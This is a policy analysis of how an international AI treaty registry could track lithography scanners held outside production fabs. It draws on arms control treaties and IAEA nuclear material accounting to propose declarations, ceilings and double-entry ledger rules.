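# Accounting for demonstration, research, spare and in-transit lithography machines in an AI treaty registry

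## Which lithography machines are outside the production fleet

A lithography machine, or scanner, prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers in a chip factory. The chips that train and run advanced AI systems depend on the best of these machines, and very few companies can build them. Some proposals for an international agreement to limit AI would therefore track the machines as well as the chips. This could be done with a registry, an up-to-date record of where every scanner is and who is responsible for it.

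No government or international body keeps an AI treaty registry of lithography machines, and there appears to be no published design for one. Most scanners would be fairly simple to account for because they stand in production fabs (factories that make chips for sale), where their owners want them running day and night, and a machine the size of a bus is hard to move unnoticed. These scanners make up the production fleet. The harder cases are machines at the manufacturer's own sites, machines in research centers, spare units, and machines in transit.

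### What a scanner does

A chip is a stack of many patterned layers. To make a layer, the fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into the scanner. The scanner shines light through a master copy of the pattern, called a mask or reticle, or bounces light off it. The optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, and the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other tools develop the film and etch the pattern into the material underneath. The fab repeats this cycle for every layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to the 2025 edition of the *Strategic report* from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the scanner business.

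The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD (critical dimension) is the width of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger numerical apertures give finer patterns.

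Scanners fall into two main families by wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers or longer. The best of them are immersion machines, which reach an NA of 1.35 by holding a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, and the newest type, High-NA EUV, has an NA of 0.55. Wavelength divided by NA is about 143 nanometers for immersion DUV, 41 for standard EUV and 25 for High-NA EUV. With the same k₁, a standard EUV machine therefore prints features less than a third as wide as an immersion DUV machine does.

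EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, is difficult to make. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how a laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of molten tin and a stronger pulse then vaporizes it into a plasma that emits the light. The light source repeats this 50,000 times a second.

As of 2025, most AI chips came from versions of the five-nanometer process at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, according to the notes to a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. These chips need EUV machines, which chipmakers use to print the most complex layers of their seven-, five- and three-nanometer chips, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. DUV machines also matter because they print the majority of layers in microchips, and a chipmaker without EUV can use them to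 print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning.

### Who makes them, and what they consist of

ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. In DUV it competes mainly with Canon and Nikon of Japan, and Chinese firms have begun to enter the market. One of them is Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that has absorbed teams from two older Chinese lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It has started mass production of immersion DUV machines, as Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Planned output was about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. China also has an EUV prototype, which was still years from production at the time of the report.

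ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, which are small numbers for a treaty body. They add up, though, because about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

A scanner is made of modules, large units that engineers can remove and replace. In an EUV machine, they include the light source, the optics, the wafer handler and the wafer stage, which holds the wafer during exposure. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of optics. The whole machine is as big as a school bus, has 100,000 parts and weighs nearly 200 tons, according to Intel's *EUV*, a short article on a machine at the company's Oregon site.

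### The life of one machine

ASML makes certain modules in the United States, Germany, South Korea, China and Taiwan, and assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, according to its *Our approach to tax*. So for months before assembly, an EUV machine exists only as separate modules in several countries.

Engineers test the finished scanner and then partly dismantle it for shipping, according to an article on ASML's supply chain by the logistics company DHL. For what ASML calls fast shipments, the company sends the machine out early and carries out the formal acceptance and part of the final testing at the customer's site. The vendor keeps other machines to show to customers, test new parts and train people. These are demonstration systems, and the vendor may later sell them.

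Machines in transit are also outside the production fleet. Intel says delivering a single EUV machine takes three Boeing 747 cargo planes, 40 freight containers and 20 trucks. A High-NA machine for Intel's site in Oregon filled 250 crates, and 250 engineers from ASML and Intel were to spend about six months installing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*. ASML used to send its systems by air but has recently begun to send some by sea, which keeps them in transit for longer.

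Intel meant to use the High-NA machine in Oregon mainly for research and development, so it did not go straight into production. New types of scanner usually start this way. In 2010 ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV system to a Samsung research facility in South Korea, and in 2008 the State University of New York had made the first full-field EUV test chips on a demonstration tool in Albany, as ASML's *Making EUV* recounts. All four High-NA systems that ASML counted as sales in 2025 also went to customers' R&D facilities, and the company expects the type to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027.

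Most scanners reach a production fab, and many stay there for decades, but some later move. The first EUV machine at Intel's factory in Leixlip, Ireland, came from the company's development fab in Oregon on four cargo planes and more than 35 trucks, according to Engineers Ireland. Owners also sell machines they no longer need, and ASML refurbishes and upgrades older ones for new buyers. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 scanners, a model from the early 1990s, are still in use. Throughout a machine's life, parts are removed for repair and replaced, and ASML has repair operations in South Korea, China and the Netherlands. Scanners are rarely retired, and even then their parts can stay in use, because ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories.

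A scanner, or a large piece of one, is outside the production fleet at several points in its life. These points fall into four groups, which are based on the life cycle and not on any treaty or industry standard.

| Group | What belongs to it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and demonstration systems | Machines in assembly or testing at the vendor, and machines that the vendor keeps to show, test or train on | The vendor |
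| Research scanners | Machines at research centers and pilot lines, where engineers develop new processes | A research center, or a chipmaker's development fab |
| Spares | Modules in stock for repairs and upgrades, and modules from machines that someone has taken apart | The vendor, its suppliers, repair centers and fabs |
| Machines in transit | Machines in crates between two sites | Carriers and warehouses, then the team that installs the machine |

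### Why a registry would have to follow them

The purpose of a registry depends on what the agreement limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest AI training runs. The coalition would check compliance by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. Hardware suits this kind of checking because it is physical. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states can place verifiable controls on chips more easily than on data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

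Monitoring known chips gives little assurance if a country can make others in a secret fab. Such a fab would need lithography scanners, and equipping it would be much harder if every scanner were listed in a common record. Governments could also use the record to check rumors in cases like the 2026 dispute over an alleged EUV machine in China.

A registry could not treat even one missing scanner as negligible. At full specification, ASML's current standard EUV model exposes 220 wafers an hour, or about 5,300 a day if it never stops. If we assume that a chip needs 20 EUV exposures, one scanner could do the EUV exposures for roughly 260 wafers a day. A real fab would get less out of the scanner, and would also need many other tools that are hard to obtain.

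An inspector who returns to a production fab after a year can expect to find the same machine on the same floor, along with a record of its output for that year. This doesn't hold outside the production fleet, most obviously because machines there are often moved. At ASML's 2025 rate of sales, each month that machines spend between leaving the factory and starting production adds about four EUV machines and 23 DUV machines to the number outside the fleet at any moment.

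Machines also change status. The scanner that Intel sent to Ireland went from development work to transit to production. A scanner in a development fab could start making chips for sale, or for a secret project, without being moved, so tracking its location would not reveal the change.

A registry that lists only whole machines would omit a High-NA scanner once it was taken apart and packed into 250 crates. It would also leave out a machine that someone had built from spare modules.

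The last difficulty is assigning responsibility. A production scanner normally has one operator, who can answer for it. A machine on its way to a customer passes from the vendor to one or more carriers, and then to a site where engineers from two companies work on it. With a fast shipment, the customer houses the machine before formally accepting it. If a module went missing at any point, each party could plausibly blame another.

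### What the draft treaty covers

No treaty of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the Yudkowsky and Soares book, deals with chipmaking equipment directly. Its drafters call it an illustrative example, note that they are not policymakers, and leave many details to annexes they have not fleshed out.

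The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, which Article VI would task with monitoring chip production and its "key inputs". The notes to the article list EUV machines as an example of a key input. No party could sell or transfer equipment for making AI chips unless the agency authorized and tracked the move. AI chips moving between parties would have a presumption of approval, but equipment would not, and the agency would first weigh the risk that the receiving country might divert it or leave the treaty. Transfers of either to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial.

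The drafters reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while the capacity to make chips lasts much longer. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. This is a good argument for controlling scanners, and it applies as much to a scanner in a crate or a laboratory as to one in a fab.

The draft has few provisions for tracking scanners, although Article V has detailed ones for AI chips. Parties would file a register of their larger chip clusters with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken or surplus chips would count as working chips until the agency certified their destruction. Article VI has no such register for scanners, no notice period and no rule for scrapping them.

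The draft leaves questions open for all four groups. It does not define "transfer", so it is unclear whether the word covers ASML moving a demonstration system between two of its own sites, or a fab sending a module away for repair. The agency would monitor facilities that produce or could produce AI chips, which might or might not include a research center's pilot line. When a monitored facility closes, the agency oversees the closure and then stops monitoring it. A later sale of the scanners would need approval, but the draft has no provision for an owner who puts them in storage.

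Article II's definition of the equipment causes a more basic problem. It covers "equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and lists lithography as an example. Read literally, this excludes a scanner in a crate and may exclude a demonstration system that only ever prints test patterns. The classification matters because the draft lets parties trade equipment for making other advanced chips among themselves without restriction. The drafters presumably did not intend a scanner to leave the treaty's scope whenever it is disconnected, and they call for a more complete list in an annex. Whoever writes that annex will have to decide whether to count machines outside production.

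## Choosing between exempting these machines and counting them separately

A treaty can treat machines outside production in one of three ways. If it exempts them, their owners neither report them nor face a limit. If it only requires owners to declare them, the registry lists every machine and inspectors can look for it, but owners may hold as many as they like. If it counts them separately, owners declare them and the parties also agree on a maximum for the class.

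Exempting these machines takes little effort, protects commercial secrets such as how many unreleased machines a vendor is testing, and saves negotiators from arguing over equipment that adds little to what the treaty limits. Declaration gives the registry each machine's location and custodian (the party answerable for it) without requiring anyone to agree on a number, which suits a class that grows and shrinks with trade. A ceiling limits what a party could gain by misusing the class, but negotiators have to settle on a number, and the industry may outgrow it within a few years.

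Arms treaties mostly use ceilings to limit a country's main forces. The draft AI treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* controls transfers of chipmaking equipment but does not cap the number of scanners. A registry could still cap the smaller classes, so that nobody labels more machines "research" or "demonstration" than those purposes need.

### What the CFE Treaty excluded

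The closest precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. It covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains and limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Article III counted every item of these types in the area unless one of seven exclusions applied. A state that claimed an exclusion had to prove that it applied, according to *Article III*, an official American commentary on the treaty's counting rules.

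The treaty did not count equipment in manufacture, including equipment being tested as part of manufacture. The scanner equivalent is a machine in assembly or on the vendor's test floor. The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, which set out what states had to report, had no entry for these items, so they were fully exempt. The case for exempting scanners is weaker because a scanner in final testing can already print wafers, while a half-built tank is no use to an army.

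The exclusion for equipment "used exclusively for the purposes of research and development" corresponds to research scanners. It might also cover a demonstration system that the vendor uses only to test new parts, but not one that it also uses to train customers. Excluded equipment was exempt from the limits, but states still had to report it. Each year they gave the total in each category and identified any declared military site that held some.

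Historical collections have no real counterpart among scanners. An owner could give an old machine to a museum, but scanners can stay in use for decades, so a machine's age is poor evidence that it is harmless.

Scanners that an owner has retired or taken apart for parts resemble decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal. A state could hold no more than 1% of its declared holdings in this condition, or 250 items if that was more, at no more than eight sites. *Article IX*, the commentary on this rule, explains that the rule let a state bring in new weapons before destroying the old ones. The cap was meant to stop states from evading the main limits by stockpiling "decommissioned" weapons. A fab that replaces a scanner also needs this overlap, and a registry would face the same risk of evasion.

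Equipment awaiting export, or being refurbished for export, was also outside the limits, with no cap on how much could be excluded. Each state reported every year how many items it excluded, and gave the location of any site that normally held more than 15 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces in total, more than five combat aircraft or more than ten attack helicopters. The same wording in a scanner treaty would exempt new machines awaiting shipment to a foreign customer and used machines that the vendor is refurbishing for resale abroad. That would include most of the finished machines at ASML, whose largest customers are outside the Netherlands.

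Internal security forces could keep certain armored vehicles and helicopters outside the limits. Scanners have no equivalent group, but this was the only exclusion that depended mainly on who held the equipment, and it later helped settle a dispute.

The transit exclusion covered only equipment crossing the treaty area between two places outside it, and only for a total of seven days. If the equipment stayed longer, the state had to report it. A tank on a train between two bases in Europe counted for the whole trip. The closest equivalent for scanners is a crated machine that changes planes in a treaty country on its way between two countries that have not joined. An ordinary delivery from the vendor to a fab in another treaty country would not qualify.

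A state also had to use all seven exclusions in line with its "normal practices". The American commentary gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declared 500, a claim the other states could reject. If a state reported an unusually high number in more than two annual exchanges in a row, it had to explain why to the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's forum for disputes, if asked.

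A registry could apply the same test to demonstration systems by comparing the number a vendor claims with the number it held in earlier years. The earlier figures would have to predate the negotiations, since a vendor that expects a limit has a reason to build up its stock. The CFE timetable would be too slow, however, because two years can pass between the first unusual report and the third. In that time, one standard EUV machine could do the exposures for about 190,000 wafers, at the 260 wafers a day estimated earlier.

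### How the Soviet Union moved army units to the navy

The most serious dispute over Article III began on the day the 22 states signed the treaty and exchanged data. The Soviet Union excluded more than 6,000 items from the count against its limits. It argued that Article III did not apply to them because they belonged to naval infantry, coastal defense, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defense and similar organizations. Some of the equipment had belonged to the army until shortly before, when the Soviet military reassigned three motorized rifle divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defense forces.

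None of the seven exclusions mentioned naval units, and the other 21 signatories rejected the argument. In February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data, which still left out almost 5,500 items. The US government then refused to send the treaty to the Senate for ratification.

The two sides settled that June without either having to give up its reading of Article III. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* describes the terms in detail. In a legally binding statement, the Soviet Union agreed to cap the equipment of its naval infantry and coastal defense forces at the levels it had declared for the day of signature. It also agreed to offset that equipment with extra cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Other states could request challenge inspections of the naval units. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armored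 personnel carriers outside the limits, under the exclusion for internal security. All other land-based equipment of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the agreed texts specifically exempted it.

A scanner registry could run into the same problem if it gave research status to any machine that a research institute owns. A chipmaker could transfer a scanner to an affiliated institute and leave it running on the same floor. It would be safer to assign the status to each machine by serial number and change it only when the registry agrees that the machine's use has changed.

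The settlement also depended on reporting. The Soviet Union disputed whether the equipment counted, but its own figures showed that the equipment existed and which organizations held it, so the other states could calculate exactly what to ask for in return. If the treaty had let states leave such units out of the data, the other states would have had to rely on intelligence estimates. On a related question about Soviet equipment, American estimates of the discrepancy fell from 20,000–40,000 items to 2,000–3,000 within a few months.

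That question concerned equipment that the Soviet Union had moved out of the treaty area before signing. The number of Soviet tanks west of the Urals fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 in November 1990. Soviet officials said they had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 east, to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. The treaty did not limit equipment there, although the Soviet Union later pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks in that region. Owners of scanners could similarly move machines to countries outside the agreement, and would have the most reason to do so in the months before the first declaration.

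The CFE rules no longer operate in full. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia tried to obstruct Western inspections when it could, and its withdrawal then ended them.

### How missile treaties handled spares, tests and transit

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Because the ban was total, it had to cover spare missiles as well as those in the field. The treaty called missiles "deployed" if they were in a declared deployment area or operating base and "non-deployed" otherwise. Each side had to eliminate both kinds. Until it was eliminated, every intermediate-range missile had to be in a deployment area, at a listed support facility or in transit.

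A transit could last no more than 25 days. The owner then had 48 hours to report when and where the missile left and arrived, how it travelled, and its locations along the way at intervals of no more than four days.

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces from 2011. It expired in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. An empty launcher therefore still counted toward the 800. The treaty allowed up to 30 days for a transit between facilities.

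New START limited each side to ten test bombers. It allowed them only at flight test centers, and test launchers only at test ranges. The test bombers also counted toward the general limit of 800, because the treaty classed them as non-deployed bombers.

Spare missiles, by contrast, had no numerical limit. The two sides declared them, kept them only at certain kinds of facility and opened those facilities to inspection. The treaty did not need to limit them because a missile needs a launcher, and it limited launchers. A scanner registry could treat spares similarly, by capping the number of spare modules of the type that is hardest to replace and requiring only declarations for the others. In an EUV machine, the hardest module to replace is probably the projection optics, which come from a single supplier.

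Both treaties also had rules for counting missiles stored or moved in separate stages. The INF Treaty counted the longest stage as a complete missile, and New START counted the first stage. If a registry counted each set of projection optics as a complete machine, a scanner packed in 250 crates would still count as one scanner. A spare set of optics would also count as one, because someone might build a machine around it.

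New START counted a missile from when it first left the factory, and a bomber from when its airframe first left the assembly building. A similar rule would count scanners too late, because a vendor can run a finished machine for months on its own premises, and some demonstration systems may never leave.

The time limits are more useful, although the number of days would have to change. The CFE Treaty's seven days is too short for a machine that travels by sea. The 25 or 30 days in the missile treaties is closer to what a shipment needs. The limit would have to apply only until the machine arrives, because installation can take months. During those months, the registry could list the machine as "in installation" at a known address.

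The INF Treaty also shows how a party can misuse a rule for tests. It allowed a party to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for use elsewhere, such as on ships. Russia used this rule to develop a banned missile, the 9M729, according to the US government statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal, but together they produced a mobile missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. The dispute led the United States to withdraw from the treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

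A ceiling on test launchers would not have prevented this, because Russia needed only the knowledge from a few flights. Research scanners pose the same problem. A laboratory could use a properly declared machine to work out how to make a prohibited chip, and a fab elsewhere could then use the process, without a count of machines revealing it.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for research

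The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets countries keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks and antidotes. Under Part VI of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

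Production has limits as well, which become lighter as the quantities get smaller:

- **The single small-scale facility.** A country that makes these chemicals does so mainly at one approved site. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 liters, and all vessels larger than five liters may hold no more than 500 liters together. Production lines may not be set up to run continuously.
- **Other approved facilities.** One further site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Sites that make more than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals may each make up to 10 kilograms.
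- **Small laboratories.** A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes has no duty to declare anything and receives no routine inspections.

The approved facilities declare their plans before each year starts and their actual production after it ends. Inspectors visit the facilities and install instruments there. When one country sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally give at least 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country.

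A national total for research scanners would work much like the one-tonne limit. The limits on vessels restrict what the equipment can do, so an operator who cheated would still be slow. A registry could limit the output of research scanners for the same reason.

The hundred-gram exemption for small laboratories doesn't suit lithography machines. A hundred grams is one ten-thousandth of the national limit, while a single EUV scanner is about 2% of ASML's EUV sales in 2025, so even a research center with one scanner is too large to exempt on the same grounds. A registry that wants a threshold would do better to set it by type of machine and leave out old DUV models that cannot print advanced chips.

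Limiting research machines to a single facility would also work poorly. A country can move a few kilograms of chemicals to one building, but the United States alone has had research scanners at Intel's site in Oregon and in Albany, New York. A list of declared research sites would serve the same purpose without forcing companies to share a cleanroom.

### Whether an exempt class becomes a hiding place

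If one class of machine has lighter rules, owners have a reason to put machines into it. The Soviet reassignment and the 9M729 tests both support this objection. It is especially serious for scanners because a demonstration or research scanner may be the same model as a production machine. An inspector might be able to recognize a training missile by looking at it, but could not tell two scanners of the same model apart that way.

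Ceilings, which are usually proposed along with declared sites and conversion rules to keep the problem small, do so only in part. Suppose a country may have ten research scanners, all of them standard EUV machines. At the rate used above, they could do the exposures for about 2,600 wafers a day, which is a lot for a class that is not supposed to make chips for sale. With a ceiling, the other parties know how bad the cheating could be, but they would also need limits on use to keep it small.

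Requiring machines to stay at declared sites would help more. Under the INF Treaty, a missile found outside the permitted places was a violation, and inspectors did not have to show what its owner meant to do with it. The same rule for scanners would make an unlisted machine in a warehouse illegal, whatever explanation its owner gave.

Conversion rules settle what happens when an item changes status. The CFE Treaty had detailed rules for tanks, armored vehicles and artillery in storage. These counted toward the overall limits but not toward the lower limits for active units, if they stayed in designated sites with a fence and no more than three gates. A state had to give 42 days' notice before removing any, and normally had to return them within 42 days. It could remove a few for maintenance without notice, up to 10% of a site's holdings in a category or ten items, whichever was fewer, and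 these still counted as stored while they were out.

A registry could require similar notice before a vendor sells a demonstration system or a research center starts commercial production. It could then close the machine's entry in one account and open it in another on the same day, much as nuclear inspectors track material between facilities. This works well for machines that move. But if a scanner in a development fab starts making chips without being moved, the owner can fail to give notice, and only a check on its use would reveal the change.

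So the objection is strong against full exemption, because other parties then have no figures to question, but weaker against classes that owners must declare. The main argument for exemption, that it saves work, is also weaker for scanners than for weapons. The CFE states had tens of thousands of tanks to track, whereas ASML sells only a few hundred scanners a year, and listing all of them would be a modest task.

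The treaty should use ceilings more sparingly. New types of scanner usually go to R&D facilities first, so a tight limit on research scanners could block a new type before it reached production. A ceiling on machines in assembly would limit how many scanners the vendor could build, which is a separate policy decision that should not be made through an accounting rule. Ceilings are best suited to machines that already work and are needed only in a certain number for their purpose.

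The recommendations below apply this reasoning to the four groups. They split two of them, because a machine in assembly needs different treatment from a demonstration system, and a dismantled scanner needs different treatment from a spare module.

| Group | Recommended status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factory systems (in assembly or testing) | Declared, with no ceiling | Their number depends on orders, but a finished machine can print wafers before it leaves the factory. |
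| Demonstration systems | Own ceiling for each vendor, based on its past holdings | They are working machines that the vendor could sell or lend, and showing, testing and training require a limited number. |
| Research scanners | Own ceiling for each country, at declared sites, with extra room for new types | They can make chips without moving, so the parties need to bound the possible output. |
| Spare modules | Declared, with a ceiling on one key module that rises with the number of machines in service | Fabs need spares for repairs, but a large enough stock would let someone build an unlisted scanner. |
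| Retired and dismantled machines | Counted as whole machines until inspectors certify their destruction | The parts remain useful, and "awaiting disposal" could otherwise become a permanent store. |
| Machines in transit | Declared, with a time limit and no separate ceiling; any ceiling that already covers the machine still applies | Their number depends on deliveries, and the main risk is that a machine never arrives. |

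## Setting up the accounts and taking the first inventory

A ceiling on demonstration systems or research scanners is of little use unless the registry records how many machines are in each class on any given day. This requires a set of accounts, rules for moving machines between them, and a reliable starting count. Bookkeepers and nuclear inspectors have long had methods for all three, and the scheme below is a proposal for adapting those methods to scanners.

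### The rules of the ledger

An account is a running record of all items in one category, such as "in transit". Every scanner should have one identity, one account and one custodian at all times.

Each machine would normally be identified by the vendor's serial number, because a count alone can easily miss a swap. Suppose a research center has ten scanners, secretly sends one away and takes in another that it never reported. An inspector who only counts machines would still find ten, but checking the serial numbers would show that one machine is missing and another shouldn't be there.

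Keeping each machine in exactly one account prevents double counting and omissions. Otherwise, a scanner that leaves the factory on June 28 and reaches its buyer on July 20 could appear in both the manufacturer's and the buyer's midyear figures, or in neither. Under this rule, the registry counts it only in the transit account on June 30.

The vendor, carrier and buyer can choose the point at which custody of a machine passes, but they have to name it in advance. The old custodian stays responsible for the machine until the new one confirms receipt.

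The registry records every movement twice, out of one account and into another, as in double-entry bookkeeping. When a scanner leaves the factory, the factory account goes down by one and the transit account goes up by one. Both entries carry the same serial number and date. If somebody reports only half of a movement, the two sides no longer match, and the serial number identifies the machine to ask about. A change of use also needs two entries. When a scanner in a development fab starts making chips for sale, it moves from the research account to the production account, even if it stays in the same place.

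For any account and any period, the book balance follows from one equation:

closing = opening + built + received − sent − dismantled

"Built" covers new machines, so normally only the vendor's factory account uses it. "Dismantled" covers machines taken apart for good, not those packed into crates for a journey. A dismantled machine moves to an account for retired and dismantled machines, where it still counts as a whole scanner until inspectors certify its destruction. The table shows one month for an invented fleet of 362 scanners.

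| Account | Opening | Built | Received | Sent | Dismantled | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's factory and demonstration sites | 20 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| In transit | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Research centers | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Production fabs | 300 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 303 |
| Retired and dismantled | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 362 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 366 |

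In the bottom row, the 12 machines received equal the 11 sent plus the one dismantled, because each of these movements has two entries. The total rises by four, the number of new machines. Apart from corrections, only a new machine can raise the total and only a certified destruction can lower it, so the registry can check the system as a whole even though individual accounts change every day.

### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

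The closest working model comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign an agreement with the agency, based on the standard terms in *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Each country must run a national accounting system, and the agency checks the figures with its own inspections.

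The system divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to determine how much material enters and leaves, and to take a physical inventory by counting or measuring what is there. Most facilities form a single area, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). A large, complicated plant may need several, and a country can combine small sites into one. Operators report material that crosses an area's boundary and certain changes inside it, such as the production of plutonium in a reactor, but they do not report movements within the area.

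A research center with two scanners could be one area. ASML's campus in Veldhoven would probably need several, so that moving a machine from final testing to a demonstration room crosses a boundary and creates a record. INFCIRC/153 also lets a country ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. ASML might want one around the hall where it assembles unreleased models, so that inspectors could concentrate on what enters and leaves.

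Four kinds of report keep the nuclear accounts up to date:

- **Initial report.** The country lists all the material it must declare, as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It has 30 days to send the list, and the agency builds a single inventory from it.
- **Inventory change report.** For each change, the country gives the date, the batch of material and, where relevant, the areas that sent and received it. The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month.
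- **Material balance report.** After a physical inventory, the country compares what it found with what its records predict, and attaches a full list of the items. This is also due within 30 days.
- **Special report.** The country must write without delay if it may have lost more material than an agreed limit. For shipments between countries, a significant delay on the way can also be a reason to report.

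Twice a year the agency sends each country a statement of the book balance for every area, so both sides can check whether their records agree. Each correction must identify the entry it corrects, rather than silently overwrite the old figure. Countries keep their records for at least five years. A scanner registry should keep its records much longer, since the machines can run for decades.

The monthly deadline would be too long for scanners. A nuclear operator can report a change on March 1 as late as April 30, and in those 60 days one standard EUV machine could do the exposures for about 15,600 wafers, at the rate used earlier. Scanner owners could report much faster because they would have few movements to report. Even if each of ASML's 327 sales in 2025 led to two movements, one out of the factory and one into the buyer's site, there would be fewer than two movements a day worldwide.

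Private companies own most scanners, so governments would also have to pass the duty on to them. The United States does this for nuclear material through a Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, *§ 75.33 Accounting reports*, which requires inventory change reports and material status reports for each IAEA material balance area.

The registry needs a rule for shipments that don't match the sender's declaration. An area that receives nuclear material first records the weight the sender declared. If it then measures a different weight, it reports a shipper–receiver difference, dated to the day it found the gap. A chip factory could do the same with a scanner. It would record one machine in 250 crates, as the vendor declared, and then check the contents. If only 249 crates had arrived, or a serial number was wrong, it would report a difference. It would leave the original shipping record unchanged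 and enter the discrepancy on a separate line in the ledger.

INFCIRC/153 also has a version of the one-custodian rule. The exporting country remains responsible for a shipment until the importing country takes over, at a point the two agree on and no later than arrival. A country is not responsible for material merely because the material passes through its territory or travels on its aircraft.

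### Why a count of scanners should balance to zero

After a physical inventory, the inspectors subtract the amount the operator found from the book balance. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for". It is positive if something is missing and negative if the operator has more than the records show.

For a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the result is almost never zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Suppose a plant starts the year with 2,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 10,000, ships 10,000 and ends with 2,000. If the typical error in each of these figures is 0.3%, the errors are 6, 30, 30 and 6 kilograms. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

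√(6² + 30² + 30² + 6²) ≈ 43 kilograms

A plant's records could easily be wrong by 40 kilograms even if nobody had taken anything, so a theft of 20 kilograms would be hard to notice. The IAEA therefore treats the missing amount as an estimate of how much someone could have diverted, not as proof of diversion, and uses statistics to judge whether it is significant.

Where an operator handles only separate, countable items, the IAEA normally expects the difference between the records and the physical count to be exactly zero. Scanners are counted whole, with no measurement error, so a difference of one always has a specific cause, such as a late report, a misread serial number or a missing machine. The registry can therefore require an explanation for every discrepancy, without first having to agree on a minimum size.

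A balance of zero shows that the machines on the list are present, but a scanner that was never entered in the books doesn't affect the balance unless an inspector happens to find it. An operator with two sites could also show the same machine at both if inspectors visited a week apart. Checking serial numbers would expose this, unless the operator had also copied the number plate. Counting both sites on the same day would make the deception even harder.

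### Estimating how large each account should be

Before the first count, it helps to know roughly what to expect. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives an estimate for any account that machines pass through:

items present = rate of arrival × average time each item stays

ASML sold 327 new and used scanners in 2025. Assuming each spent 30 days in transit, they spent 9,810 machine-days in transit that year, or an average of about 27 scanners in transit on any given day. If more machines go by sea and the average trip takes 45 days, the number rises to about 40.

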